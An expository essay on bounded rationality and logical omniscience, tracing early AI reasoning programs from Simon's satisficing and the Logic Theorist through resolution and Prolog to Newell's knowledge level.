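# Bounded rationality and what artificial agents know, from Newell onward

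## Why no agent can draw every conclusion from what it knows

Bounded rationality is rational choice by an agent with limited time, memory and information. The economist Herbert Simon named the idea in the 1950s, and it applies to anything that acts on what it knows, whether a person, a firm or a robot. An agent may lack facts, but it may also fail to work out what follows from the facts it has. In some sense it already has those conclusions, but working them out takes effort, and it may not have enough time or memory to do so. Researchers in artificial intelligence met this problem as soon as they wrote programs that reason from stored statements. In 1982 Allen Newell, one of the field's founders, proposed describing what such a program knows without describing how it stores the knowledge. Many later theorists have built on his proposal or disputed it, and much of the debate is about whether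 an agent already knows the conclusions it has not yet worked out.

### A small knowledge base and its closure

An agent's knowledge base is the finite collection of statements that someone has given it or that it has stored. A delivery robot might have just two statements, p and "if p, then q", where p is "the lift is out of order" and q is "parcels go by the stairs". The deductive closure of the knowledge base is the set of all statements that follow logically from it, meaning those that must be true if every statement in the knowledge base is true.

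The robot's closure contains q, "p and q", "p or it is raining in Lima", and p joined to itself by "and" any number of times. So even two statements have infinitely many consequences, and no finite memory can hold them all.

One might reply that nearly all of this is padding. For a language this small the reply is right, as a truth table makes clear:

| Row | p | q | p implies q |
|---|---|---|---|
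| 1 | true | true | true |
| 2 | true | false | false |
| 3 | false | true | true |
| 4 | false | false | true |

Only row 1 makes both of the robot's statements true. Two statements about p and q are equivalent if they agree in all four rows. Four rows allow 16 patterns of true and false, and eight of these have "true" in row 1, so the closure has eight members, counting equivalent statements as one. Five basic statements give 32 rows, and a knowledge base that is true in only one of them has 2³¹ non-equivalent consequences, a little over two billion. In a language that can talk about objects in general, a knowledge base can have infinitely many non-equivalent consequences. For example, "0 is a number" and "the successor of every number is a number" together imply that 1 is a number, that 2 is a number, and so on without end.

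### The cost of checking one consequence

But to answer a question, an agent only needs to check whether a particular statement belongs to its closure, not write out the whole closure. How hard this check is depends on the language in which the agent's knowledge is expressed.

Propositional logic treats basic statements as unanalysed wholes and joins them with "and", "or", "not" and "implies". A statement follows from the knowledge base if it is true in every row of the truth table where the whole knowledge base is true. Checking the rows always gives an answer eventually, but a table for n basic statements has 2ⁿ rows, so each new basic statement doubles the number of rows. Computer scientists call a task tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the input, such as n² or n³, and 2ⁿ grows faster than any polynomial.

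There is probably no alternative to the truth table that is fast on every input. Halpern and Pucella note in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* that deciding whether a propositional formula is valid, meaning true in every row, is co-NP-complete. Checking consequence is the same task, since q follows from some premises exactly when the formula "the premises imply q" is valid. "Co-NP" means that every "no" has a short proof. To show that q does not follow, one can give a single row in which the premises are true and q is false, which anyone can check quickly. Nobody knows of a comparable proof for every "yes". "Complete" means that every other problem with quickly checkable "no" answers can be translated, in polynomial time, into a question about propositional validity, so a fast general method for validity would give a fast method for all of them.

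A tractable procedure for propositional consequence would show that P equals NP, where P is the class of problems that a machine can solve in polynomial time and NP the class whose "yes" answers it can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, many regard this conjecture as the most fundamental in the theory of computing. It remains unproved, so the claim that no such procedure exists is a strong expectation rather than a theorem.

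In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Christopher Cherniak (1988) calculated how long even an extremely fast computer would need to test beliefs for consistency with a truth table. He imagined a computer that checks one row in the time light takes to cross a proton, or about 2.9 × 10²³ rows a second. A set of beliefs is consistent if at least one row makes all of them true. The same test solves the consequence problem, because q follows from a set of beliefs exactly when adding "not q" makes the set inconsistent. In 20 billion years, Cherniak's figure for the age of the universe, the computer would check fewer than 2 × 10⁴¹ rows. Beliefs that involve 138 logically independent propositions need 2¹³⁸ rows, about 3.5 × 10⁴¹, which would take roughly 38 billion years.

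Cosmologists now put the age of the universe at about 13.8 billion years, which lowers the largest manageable case only from 137 propositions to 136. A machine a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more. Cherniak roughly estimates that a human mind holds around three million items, counting words, facts, memories and skills.

The example depends on using a truth table, which is about the slowest way to test consistency. SAT solvers, programs that rule out whole blocks of rows at once, routinely settle formulas with many thousands of basic statements. But every known method takes exponentially long on some inputs, and an agent has no guarantee that its beliefs are an easy case.

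### When no procedure exists

First-order logic, which Cherniak calls by its older name, predicate calculus, adds names for objects, relations between them, and the words "every" and "some". Truth tables no longer help, because there may be infinitely many objects and infinitely many ways to interpret the relations. In 1936 the logician Alonzo Church proved that consequence in this language is undecidable, meaning that no procedure will always stop with a correct yes or no when asked whether a given sentence follows from given premises.

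For any computer program, a finite list of first-order sentences can describe how it runs, so that "the program eventually stops" follows from the list exactly when the program does stop. A procedure that could decide every first-order consequence could therefore decide which programs stop. Alan Turing showed at about the same time that no procedure can decide which programs stop, so none can decide every first-order consequence.

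Proofs are finite, so an agent that checks all possible proofs one by one will, given enough time, find a proof of any sentence that follows from what it knows. If the sentence does not follow, the search may never end, and the agent has no general way to tell whether to stop or keep searching. More speed and memory would not remove this obstacle, though enough of both would let the agent complete any truth table. Cherniak pointed out that standard models of rationality require an agent to be able to determine whether any sentence follows from any premises, which no algorithm can do. He was surprised to find no earlier discussion of the point.

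People also miss conclusions that would take almost no effort to draw. In an example from Cherniak's *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (1983), Jones proves that a = b at one stage of a long derivation and that b = c at another, and still believes both, but cannot say whether a = c. In another, Smith knows that flames ignite petrol, yet lights a match to see whether a petrol tank is empty. Cherniak explains that a person can use two beliefs as premises only when both are in short-term memory, which holds about six items, and that long-term memory keeps its contents in separate files. Smith looked under "means of illumination" and not under "means of ignition". These are illustrations rather than experiments, but Cherniak adds a real case. At least a decade before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds leave clear spots in bacterial cultures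 and that a clear spot means no bacterial growth, but they did not consider that the mould might be releasing something antibacterial. In all three cases the logic is trivial, and the difficulty is in bringing the premises together. Cherniak would replace the standard of perfect deduction with one under which a rational agent makes "some, but not all" of the useful inferences open to it.

### Knowledge as truth in every possible world

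The standard formal theory of knowledge cannot accommodate Jones or Smith. It goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. *Steps out of Logical Omniscience* (Solaki 2017) explains that his 1962 work treats knowing as narrowing down which of many possible worlds is the actual one. A possible world is a complete way things could be, in which every statement is either true or false. According to *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, Hintikka himself once called this use of the phrase a symptom of "intellectual megalomania". For the robot, the four rows of the truth table can serve as the worlds.

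A simple version of the model has three parts: a set W of worlds, a subset W′ containing the worlds that the agent considers possible, and an assignment of true or false to each basic statement at each world. The formula Kφ, read "the agent knows that φ", is true exactly when φ is true at every world in W′. (In a fuller version, W′ can vary with the world the agent is in.)

Before the robot learns anything, W′ contains all four rows. Learning p removes rows 3 and 4, and learning "p implies q" removes row 2. Only row 1 is left, and q is true there, so the robot knows q without having been told it or having performed an inference.

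Two principles hold in every model of this kind:

- **The closure axiom.** If the agent knows p and knows that p implies q, it knows q. In symbols, (Kp ∧ K(p ⇒ q)) ⇒ Kq. If p and "p implies q" are both true at every world in W′, then q is true at every one of those worlds as well.
- **The rule for valid formulas.** If φ is valid, the agent knows φ. A valid formula is true at all worlds, and therefore at all worlds in W′.

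Together they yield logical omniscience, the property of knowing every logical consequence of what one knows. The argument is short:

1. Suppose that the agent knows ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on up to ψₙ, and that φ follows from them.
2. Then the long conditional "ψ₁ implies (ψ₂ implies (… (ψₙ implies φ)))" is valid, since no world makes all the ψs true and φ false.
3. By the rule for valid formulas, the agent knows the long conditional.
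4. The agent also knows ψ₁, so by the closure axiom it knows the part of the conditional that comes after "ψ₁ implies".
5. The same move with ψ₂, and then with each of the others up to ψₙ, leaves φ. The agent knows φ.

The closure axiom alone would let the agent draw only the conclusions that follow from conditionals it happened to know. The rule for valid formulas adds every valid formula to its knowledge, however long the formula is and however little time or memory the agent has. For instance, an agent in this model knows every valid formula with 138 basic statements, including any that would take Cherniak's machine longer to check than the universe has existed.

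Solaki objects that even the brightest mathematician may know all the axioms of set theory without knowing everything that follows from them, and that many games would be pointless if seeing the state of play were enough to know the winning strategy. Cryptography, which Halpern and Pucella also raise, is an even clearer case. Some ciphers are safe only because an eavesdropper who sees a very large number cannot find its prime factors in any reasonable time. The factors follow from the number and the rules of arithmetic, so a logically omniscient eavesdropper would already know them and could break the cipher.

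Inconsistent information creates another problem, because no world fits it and W′ is then empty. Every statement is true at "every world in W′", since W′ contains no world where it is false, so the agent counts as knowing everything, including falsehoods. One can forbid an empty W′, but then no agent can hold inconsistent beliefs. Neither option fits people as Cherniak describes them, with so many beliefs, so divided into files, that they very probably hold contradictions they have never noticed.

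### What closure might describe

The rival theories of what an agent knows disagree about whether closure is an error about agents, a useful idealisation, or a correct account of something other than belief.

The evidence above supports calling logical omniscience an error. Real agents do not know all the consequences of what they know, and a theory that assumes they do will make wrong predictions about mathematicians, chess players and code-breakers. Halpern and Pucella accept that logical omniscience is not always a problem, and it does seem harmless where the reasoning is easy for the agent. Physics can likewise use frictionless planes because friction is usually a small correction, but a defender of logical omniscience cannot rely on that comparison in cryptography, where the difficulty of reasoning is the entire subject.

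A more ambitious defence is that closure describes what an ideally rational person would know. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, considers a version on which logical omniscience is a fair demand to make of such a person, and argues that it is indefensible on any interpretation of "ideally rational". Undecidability is also a problem for the ideal. Closure is a limit that better agents approach in one respect, since an agent that searches for proofs gets closer to it the longer it runs. But the standard models usually also include negative introspection, the principle that an agent that does not know φ knows that it does not. To satisfy this principle, an agent that reasons in first-order logic would have to recognise every sentence that does not follow from its knowledge base, and by Church's theorem no procedure can do that.

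The remaining view is that closure holds for the information an agent has, whether or not the agent has worked out what follows from it. The robot's two statements exclude three of the four rows even if the robot never concludes anything about the stairs. Newell accepted closure for knowledge as he defined it. Other writers distinguish explicit belief, which the agent actively holds to be true, from implicit belief, which follows from explicit belief whether or not the agent has noticed. But knowledge in this sense may predict very little about what the agent will do. An eavesdropper who "knows" the prime factors only because they follow from the public number behaves exactly like one who has no idea what they are.

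A better theory would have to represent which information an agent can access. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher writing in 2026, would like a theory that does this without committing to how the agent stores the information, but he thinks it is not obvious that this can be done. *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience* objects to the habit of starting from a logic with omniscience built in and then adjusting it. It argues that without some criterion for measuring what a person knows, such adjustments skip the fundamental problem: "what is it that we are trying to model?"

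## How early AI programs coped with too many possible inferences

An early AI program that tried every legal inference, or every legal chess move, would never have finished. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell concluded that intelligence consists largely of choosing which few possibilities to examine. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture, describes problem solving as a search through structures of symbols, and the task of intelligence as keeping that search from growing exponentially. Twenty years earlier, Simon had applied a similar idea to how people choose.

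### Taking the first acceptable option

Economists of the 1950s usually assumed an agent who can put a value on every outcome, rank all outcomes consistently and, where the result is uncertain, attach a probability to each. In 1955 Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, objected that there was no evidence of people doing these calculations in any complex situation. He proposed a simpler procedure:

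1. The agent sets an aspiration level, which divides outcomes into satisfactory ones (value 1) and unsatisfactory ones (value 0).
2. It examines its options one at a time.
3. It takes the first option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, and looks no further.

Simon later named this satisficing. The agent's aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so an agent that keeps failing will eventually find something acceptable.

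Simon's example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. An economist might object that $16,000 and $25,000 are then both acceptable, though any sensible seller prefers $25,000. Simon replied that offers often arrive in sequence, so the seller may have to accept or refuse $16,000 before he knows whether anyone will offer $25,000.

Simon gave no probabilities for these prices, but we can assume some to calculate what the rule costs the seller. Suppose one offer arrives each day, it is equally likely to be $12,000, $16,000 or $25,000, and the seller must take whatever comes on the third day. He can find the best policy by working backwards. The average offer on day three is $17,667, so on day two he should refuse $16,000 and accept only $25,000. If he refuses the first day's offer, he can therefore expect an average of (25,000 + 2 × 17,667) / 3, or about $20,111,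 so he should refuse $16,000 on day one as well.

| Seller | Minimum on day 1 | Minimum on day 2 | Average sale price | Average day of sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | $20,111 | $17,667 | $21,741 | 2.1 |
| Satisficing | $15,000 | $15,000 | $20,185 | 1.4 |

The satisficing seller gives up $1,556 on average, about 7 per cent, but he sells sooner and needs no probabilities. In his appendix Simon derived the general form of the optimal rule, which sets each day's minimum at the expected price if the house does not sell that day. He pointed out that using this rule requires "virtually complete information" about the offers still to come.

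The result depends on a sensible aspiration level. With a minimum of $11,000 this seller takes the first offer, and with a minimum of $26,000 he always waits until day three. In both cases he averages only $17,667. Simon's seller starts with a high price, watches the offers and adjusts, which is plausible but doesn't guarantee a sensible level. One could ask the seller to find the best aspiration level, or the best amount of searching, but that calculation is harder than the one he was trying to avoid. Simon's answer was that an agent does not generally know what further search would take or gain. Later theorists made that the central question and called it "the value of computation".

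Simon also tried the procedure on two middle-game chess positions. Eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. Because he looked for a move that led to a clearly won position rather than the best move, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines in each case. Two positions that he chose himself are weak evidence about chess in general, but they show how much searching the procedure can save.

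### The Logic Theorist

Newell, Simon and the RAND programmer Cliff Shaw then built the Logic Theorist, a program that searched selectively for proofs. According to Laird and Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), the three had started with geometry and switched to propositional logic partly because Simon owned a copy of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. Simon simulated the program by hand on 15 December 1955, and it produced its first proof on a computer on 9 August 1956.

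Newell and Simon's report *The Logic Theory Machine* (1956) contrasted its methods with the systematic algorithms that computers ordinarily ran. The program relied on heuristics, rules that guide a search towards likely solutions without guaranteeing one. Its main heuristic was to start from the theorem it had to prove and work backwards towards the axioms. It had these methods:

| Method | Target | What the program looks for in memory | What it must then prove |
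|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | B | An axiom or proved theorem that turns into B when the program replaces its variables or rewrites its connectives by definition | Nothing |
| Detachment | B | "A implies B" | A |
| Forward chaining | "A implies C" | "A implies B" | "B implies C" |
| Backward chaining | "A implies C" | "B implies C" | "A implies B" |

The program tries substitution first. If that fails, it uses detachment and chaining to produce new targets, and tries substitution on each one immediately. If substitution fails on a target, the program adds it to a list, and later applies detachment and chaining to the listed targets in turn. It stops when substitution succeeds, or when it runs out of targets, time or memory. The proof is the successful chain of targets read in reverse.

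The Logic Theorist proves its first theorem, number 2.01 in *Principia*, by substitution alone. The theorem is "(p implies not-p) implies not-p". Substituting not-p for A in the program's axiom "(A or A) implies A" gives "(not-p or not-p) implies not-p". *Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q", so "not-p or not-p" can be rewritten as "p implies not-p", which gives the theorem.

Suppose the delivery robot has to prove "if the lift is out of order, parcels arrive late", and has stored "if the lift is out of order, parcels go by the stairs". With forward chaining, it then only has to prove "if parcels go by the stairs, they arrive late". The robot never considers the millions of other things that follow from a broken lift.

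Newell, Shaw and Simon (1957), in *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine*, compared their program with a procedure they called the British Museum algorithm, after the monkeys who might type out all the museum's books given enough time. The algorithm starts from the axioms, generates every one-step proof, then every two-step proof, and so on, and checks whether each result is the theorem to be proved.

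Newell, Shaw and Simon gave the Logic Theorist the first 52 theorems of chapter 2 of *Principia* in order, with the axioms in its memory, and let it reuse what it had proved. It proved 38 of them, about half in less than a minute each, most of the others in one to five minutes, and a few in 15 to 45 minutes. The British Museum algorithm would reach theorem 2.01 among its first 42 results and five of the chapter's theorems among its first 246, but only one more in the first thousand. The researchers guessed that proving the whole chapter this way might take a hundred million proofs and hundreds of thousands of years of computing.

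This is strong evidence against blind generation of proofs, but the British Museum algorithm is a very weak baseline. No theorem in the chapter has more than four basic statements, so a truth table of at most 16 rows is enough to check whether each one is valid, although it would not yield a proof from *Principia*'s axioms. Around 1959 the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that did produce proofs, in a different system of rules, and its well-designed algorithm did better than the heuristics in this domain. Each of Wang's rules, applied backwards, removes one "and", "or", "not" or "implies" from the formula, so the search always ends. His program proved all of the more than 200 purely propositional theorems in *Principia* in under three minutes of actual computing, on a faster machine.

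Newell, Shaw and Simon built the Logic Theorist with a different aim from Wang's. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), they required a theory of problem solving to explain which processes a person uses and to predict how well the person will do. Wang's program doesn't help with either. Its advantage also depends on propositional logic having a mechanical test that always ends, and ends quickly on formulas of this size. Most other subjects have no such test.

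### Having the facts and finding the answer

The Logic Theorist's skill lay mostly in methods its programmers had written for logic. John McCarthy wanted a program that people could improve simply by telling it things. His 1959 paper *Programs with Common Sense* proposed an "advice taker" that would store what it knew as sentences of a formal language and decide what to do by deduction.

His example is a man at his desk who wants to get to the airport. The program has sentences for the facts that the desk and the car are at home, that home and the airport are in the same county, that one can walk around at home and that one can drive within the county. From these it deduces that the man can walk to the car and then drive to the airport, and that he should do so. To change the plan, one would add a sentence, such as "the car has a flat tyre", and leave the program alone. (In this early logic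 an added sentence could not actually cancel the old conclusion unless the rule about driving already mentioned tyres, a difficulty that occupied McCarthy for decades.)

When McCarthy presented the proposal at a conference in 1958, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel asked how a machine with millions of facts in memory would pick out the few it needed as premises. McCarthy had in effect made that selection himself, because his example contained just a dozen sentences about one journey.

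Ten years later, in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) divided intelligence into an epistemological part, which represents the world in a form from which solutions follow, and a heuristic part, which finds the solutions and decides what to do. They thought that most work in AI so far had gone into the heuristic part, and they confined themselves to the epistemological part. They illustrated the division with an imaginary "Missouri program", named after the state's "Show me" motto, which never looks for a proof. The experimenter supplies the steps, and the program checks them and acts if they are valid.

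McCarthy and Hayes called a representation epistemologically adequate if an agent can use it in practice to express the facts it has. A description of the world as particles with forces between them might be true, but nobody could use it to record that John is at home or that his telephone number is 321-7580. They tentatively called a representation heuristically adequate if its language can express the reasoning that an agent actually goes through in solving a problem. By 1977 McCarthy was defining heuristic adequacy in terms of speed. He considered a theory epistemologically adequate if some program, however fast it had to run, could reach the goal by deduction from it, and heuristically inadequate if no program could do so at a reasonable speed.

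An agent's information is adequate for a problem when one can deduce from its knowledge base that some course of action will solve it. The axioms of *Principia* are adequate in this sense for all 52 theorems that the Logic Theorist attempted, including the 14 it failed to prove. This definition lets a researcher ask what an agent would need to be told without first solving the problem of search. Its weakness is that a representation can meet this standard and still be useless in practice, and researchers may not discover this until they build the program.

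### One rule for all reasoning

A general mechanism for the heuristic part seemed to arrive in 1965, when Alan Robinson published resolution, a rule of inference that he had designed for machines and not for human readers. It operates on clauses. A clause consists of basic statements or their negations with "or" between them. If one clause contains a statement L and another contains not-L, the rule drops both and combines the rest:

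from "A or L" and "B or not-L", infer "A or B".

If L is false, the first clause can be true only if A is true. If L is true, the second can be true only if B is. So whenever both clauses are true, "A or B" is true too.

The robot's conditional, "if p, then q", becomes the clause "not-p or q". Its other statement, p, is already a clause. Resolving the two removes p and leaves q, so parcels go by the stairs. Programs normally used resolution to look for a contradiction. To prove q, the program adds not-q to the knowledge base, resolves it with "not-p or q" to get not-p, and resolves that with p, which leaves an empty clause. An empty clause cannot be true, so p and "not-p or q" are inconsistent with not-q, and q follows from them.

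In first-order logic, clauses also contain variables, and the program has to find values that make two statements match, a step called unification. Given "for every lift x, either x is working or parcels go by the stairs next to x" and "lift 3 is not working", it sets x to lift 3 and concludes that parcels go by the stairs next to lift 3. Earlier programs had tried one object after another. Robinson proved that if a set of clauses is inconsistent, repeated resolution will eventually produce the empty clause without any other rule of inference. If the clauses are consistent, the program may run forever, as Church's theorem implies for any such procedure.

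Newell (1981), in *The Knowledge Level*, recalled that the technique advanced quickly and that many people thought they now had a general-purpose reasoning engine. Within about five years, he wrote, it was clear that the engine could not prove theorems that people find hard, do mathematics outside logic, or plan a robot's actions.

Resolution determines which inferences are legal but not which ones to make. A knowledge base with 1,000 clauses has 499,500 pairs to consider, and each successful resolution adds another clause to pair with all the others. A robot with facts about Lima's weather would combine them as readily as its facts about stairs. Researchers found ways to cut the search. The set-of-support strategy, for example, begins with the negated goal and never combines two background facts with each other. But these restrictions were the same for every subject. A person planning a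 delivery uses rules of thumb about deliveries, and a uniform procedure had no way to use them.

### Was logic to blame?

Many researchers took up the slogan that uniform procedures will not work, and new programming languages followed, including Planner, Conniver and QA4. In Planner, which Carl Hewitt developed at MIT, a programmer stores a piece of knowledge together with instructions for using it. The robot's conditional could become "to show that parcels go by the stairs, try to show that the lift is out of order", or "on learning that the lift is out of order, record that parcels go by the stairs". With the first version, the program does nothing until someone asks about the stairs, while with the second it draws the conclusion as soon as it learns that the lift is out of order.

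Either version prevents many useless inferences, but it also prevents some useful ones. Suppose the robot learns that parcels are not going by the stairs. It follows that the lift is working, but the robot won't reach this conclusion unless the programmer has foreseen the need and written a third instruction. Planner also went back automatically to try another option whenever an attempt failed, which could waste as much time as the old theorem provers did. In Conniver, the programmer decided whether to go back.

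Newell thought this work had been immensely productive but had left behind an exaggerated belief that logic is bad for AI. Patrick Hayes attacked this belief in his 1977 paper *In Defence of Logic*. He argued that logic is a language for stating what is the case, with a precise account of what its sentences mean. It includes no procedure for using them, so the failure of resolution provers was evidence against their method of control, not against the language. A researcher who replaces sentences with procedures still has to explain what the procedures represent about the world, and logic already provides that kind of explanation.

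Prolog, which Alain Colmerauer's group in Marseille created in 1972, gives Hayes's position considerable support. A Prolog program is a list of logical sentences of a restricted form, and the system runs them using a version of resolution that always takes the sentences in the order the programmer listed them. People wrote useful programs this way. Newell (1982), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, dated the dispute between procedural and declarative representation (knowledge as instructions or as statements) to the 1970s and attributed its revival in 1980 to Prolog.

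But Prolog also shows what the other side was worried about. Take the rule "x is above z if x is above some y, and that y is above z". If the programmer lists this rule before the facts about which object is above which, Prolog keeps applying the rule to its own first condition and never reaches the facts. If the facts come first, it finds answers. Both lists have the same logical consequences, so someone who knows the right order knows something that the sentences, read as logic, leave out. Hayes could accept this and ask for a separate language for advice about control. That seems to me the stronger position, because it keeps what the robot has been told separate from guesses about when it will need it.

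Even better control cannot make every resolution proof short. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that some valid propositional formulas have no short resolution proof. One family of these formulas expresses that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes. The shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with n, so even a program that always chose the right next step would take too long when n is large. Some other systems of logical rules can prove the same formulas in a polynomial number of steps. Haken's result therefore does not undermine Hayes's defence of logic as a language, but it shows that control was not the only problem with resolution.

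Newell saw the remaining hostility to logic as one sign that the field had no clear idea of what knowledge is, as distinct from the data structures that hold it. He proposed the knowledge level to supply that idea.

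## Newell's view that knowledge can be described apart from its encoding

Newell introduced the knowledge level on 19 August 1980 at Stanford, in the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, and published it in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1982. He was worried about the quarrel over logic and also about the wider disagreement among researchers in knowledge representation. Ron Brachman and Brian Smith had recently sent these researchers a long questionnaire about their systems and opinions. The replies, about 80 of them at around ten pages each, showed no consensus on any question of substance, and one respondent called standard practice in the area "the scandal of AI".

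Newell noticed that researchers used "representation" almost as a technical term, for data structures together with the operations that read and write them, but used "knowledge" loosely, for whatever a representation has. He thought knowledge deserved its own definition, and that AI researchers already followed one in practice without having stated it.

### A level above the program

Engineers can describe the same computer as a set of electrical devices, as circuits with voltages and currents, as logic that operates on bits, or as a program that operates on symbols. Newell called the last of these the symbol level. Each level has a medium, components that process it, rules for assembling them, and laws that determine how the assembled system behaves. Each level makes sense by itself, so programmers can work while knowing almost nothing about voltages. An engineer can also define everything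 at one level in terms of the level below.

Newell insisted that these levels reflect how the world is and are not just convenient ways of talking. Anyone can describe any object by its mass alone, but not every electronic circuit can be described in bits, because a circuit's voltages need not settle into two distinct values. Whether another level exists above the symbol level is therefore a factual question. Newell hypothesized that one does, with knowledge as its medium and the principle of rationality as its law of behaviour. He allowed that the hypothesis might be anything from "dead wrong to slightly askew".

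| | Register-transfer level (logic on groups of bits) | Symbol level | Knowledge level |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Digital system | Computer | Agent |
| Medium | Groups of bits | Symbols and expressions | Knowledge |
| Components | Registers and functional units | Memories and operations | Goals, actions and a body |
| Rules of assembly | Transfer paths | Designation and association | None |
| Law of behaviour | Logical operations | Step-by-step interpretation | Principle of rationality |

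The knowledge level differs from the lower levels in four ways, which Newell called surprises. At the lower levels, engineers get variety by connecting a few kinds of components in many ways. But a knowledge-level agent always has the same parts, and two agents with the same body differ only in what they know and what they want. Their knowledge has no capacity limit or internal arrangement.

A circuit's behaviour also builds up from the local effects of its components, whereas the principle of rationality connects knowledge, goals and actions all at once, with no mechanism in between. Newell compared it to Fermat's principle in optics, under which light travels between two points by the path that takes the least time. A physicist can use it to predict the path without following the light from place to place.

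A program and its input determine what a computer will do next, but even a full description of an agent's knowledge and goals often leaves several actions open. Knowledge also can't be located in particular memory cells the way a symbolic expression can. At the symbol level, knowledge corresponds to data structures together with the processes that use them.

### Choosing actions from goals

According to the principle of rationality, an agent selects an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. "Selects" here means only that the agent puts the action on a shortlist. Newell added two auxiliary principles. If several actions lead to the same goal, they all go on the list, because the goal gives no reason to prefer one. If the agent has two goals, and the actions in set A₁ lead to one and those in A₂ to the other, the list shrinks to the actions that serve both, A₁ ∩ A₂.

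Suppose the delivery robot has to take a parcel to the third floor, and knows that the stairs, the goods lift and an outside ramp all lead there. It also knows that it is raining, and it has the goals of keeping the parcel dry and saving its battery:

- For reaching the third floor, the list is {stairs, goods lift, ramp}.
- For keeping the parcel dry, it is {stairs, goods lift}.
- For saving the battery, it is {goods lift, ramp}.

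Only the goods lift is on all three lists, so an observer who has never seen the robot's program can predict that the robot will choose it. The prediction holds even if the goods lift has just broken down, unless the robot knows about the breakdown. In that case, the goods lift drops off every list, and no remaining action satisfies all three goals.

One could then rank the goals, or assign probabilities and values to the outcomes. Newell thought that decision theorists had explored this approach thoroughly and that it would never yield a principle that always determines the action. He knew that utility theory can appear to provide one by giving the agent complete preferences over every situation, but he objected that such preferences determine the action directly and no longer connect it to a goal through the agent's knowledge. A decision theorist could fairly reply that the agent's probabilities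 still make that connection, since they represent what it expects each action to lead to.

Newell called the knowledge level radically incomplete because an agent's knowledge and goals may not be enough to predict whole ranges of its behaviour. He illustrated this with Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a king makes his daughter's lover choose between two doors. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a beautiful woman whom the lover must marry if he opens her door. The princess finds out which is which and signals a door to him. He opens it at once, and the story ends by asking whether the lady or the tiger came out. An observer who knew everything the princess knew, and knew that she wanted both to save her lover and to keep him from her rival, still could not say which door she chose. Newell did not see this as a fault in the theory, because the princess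 herself faces the dilemma.

### Defining knowledge by what it does

Newell defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that the agent's behaviour follows from the principle of rationality. If the robot has parcels for the upper floors but always passes the lift and climbs the stairs, an observer may ascribe to it the knowledge that the lift is out of order. The ascription is the same whether the robot stores this knowledge as a sentence, as a single bit in a table of equipment, or as a map with the lift left out.

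Observers can do this without a theory of the robot's mechanism. They can imagine having the robot's goals in its surroundings and work out what they would do themselves. This works because the robot's knowledge is mostly about the outside world, which observers can see too. Newell thought this explained why people find such descriptions natural.

He also argued that no finite structure could *be* the knowledge. In a chess position, for example, a player could know whether the queen can take the pawn now, next move, if the bishop moves, or if the rook is ever taken. The player could know any truth about the position that might affect a good player's choice, and the list of such truths has no obvious end. Newell considered the objection that both the player and the position are finite. He replied that an observer at a distance can't set a limit on the truths the player will be able to use,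 because that would require a model of the player's thinking, which the knowledge level excludes. A table listing the right actions for every goal in every situation would be infinite, so an agent can only produce entries as it needs them.

This reply does not quite establish the conclusion. An observer's inability to state a limit doesn't show that there is none, and under rules that end long games as draws, only finitely many games can follow from a given position. A knowledge base in first-order logic would have been a better example for Newell, since it can have infinitely many non-equivalent consequences. Even then, a finite knowledge base and a finite program can generate the consequences one after another. His argument does show that an agent's knowledge is not the same as a list of stored statements, because stored statements affect nothing until some process uses them.

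### The same knowledge with cheaper access

Newell summed up the relation between the levels in the slogan "Representation = Knowledge + Access". A representation encodes a body of knowledge and determines how much computation it takes to access each part.

The mutilated checkerboard, a puzzle Newell discussed elsewhere in the address, shows how much access can matter. An ordinary board has 64 squares, and 32 dominoes will cover it if each covers two neighbouring squares. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left after two diagonally opposite corners are cut off.

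One way to represent the problem is as a search through all the ways of laying down dominoes. The complete board has 12,988,816 coverings, and a search of the mutilated board runs into an enormous number of dead ends. The other way is to count colours. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so no covering is possible, because 31 dominoes would need 31 squares of each.

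The colours add no information, because a square's colour depends only on whether its row number plus its column number is odd or even. The rules of the puzzle imply the answer in both representations, so at the knowledge level an agent that has the rules already knows it. The representations differ only in how much computation the agent needs to reach the answer. In 2001 Stefan Dantchev and Søren Riis proved that the shortest resolution proof for this puzzle grows exponentially with the side of the board, while counting the colours takes a number of steps proportional to the number of squares. Newell remarked that nobody had yet found a reasonable way even to give a program the task of finding the good representation.

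The slogan also allowed Newell to give logic two roles. He considered it indispensable as a language for working out exactly what knowledge a data structure contains. He thought it was one candidate among many for the encoding inside an agent, and the failures of resolution counted against it only in that role. He once asked McCarthy in public whether logic was a tool for analysing knowledge rather than for reasoning by agents, and McCarthy "denied it flat out".

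The same division applies to research results. Newell placed the main contribution of MYCIN, a medical program, at the knowledge level because it captured what expert doctors know and used familiar methods of inference. Hans Berliner's work on his backgammon program, by contrast, was an advance at the symbol level. He greatly improved the program by removing sudden jumps in how it scored positions, without adding any new knowledge of backgammon.

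### Ascribing every consequence

If an agent knows a set of sentences, Newell ascribes to it everything that can be inferred from them, a property called deductive closure. He acknowledged that people cannot know all the implications of an arbitrary set of axioms, and that philosophers had long treated such counterexamples as fatal. He answered that the knowledge level is only an approximation, often a poor one, and that the symbol level is a second approximation to fall back on.

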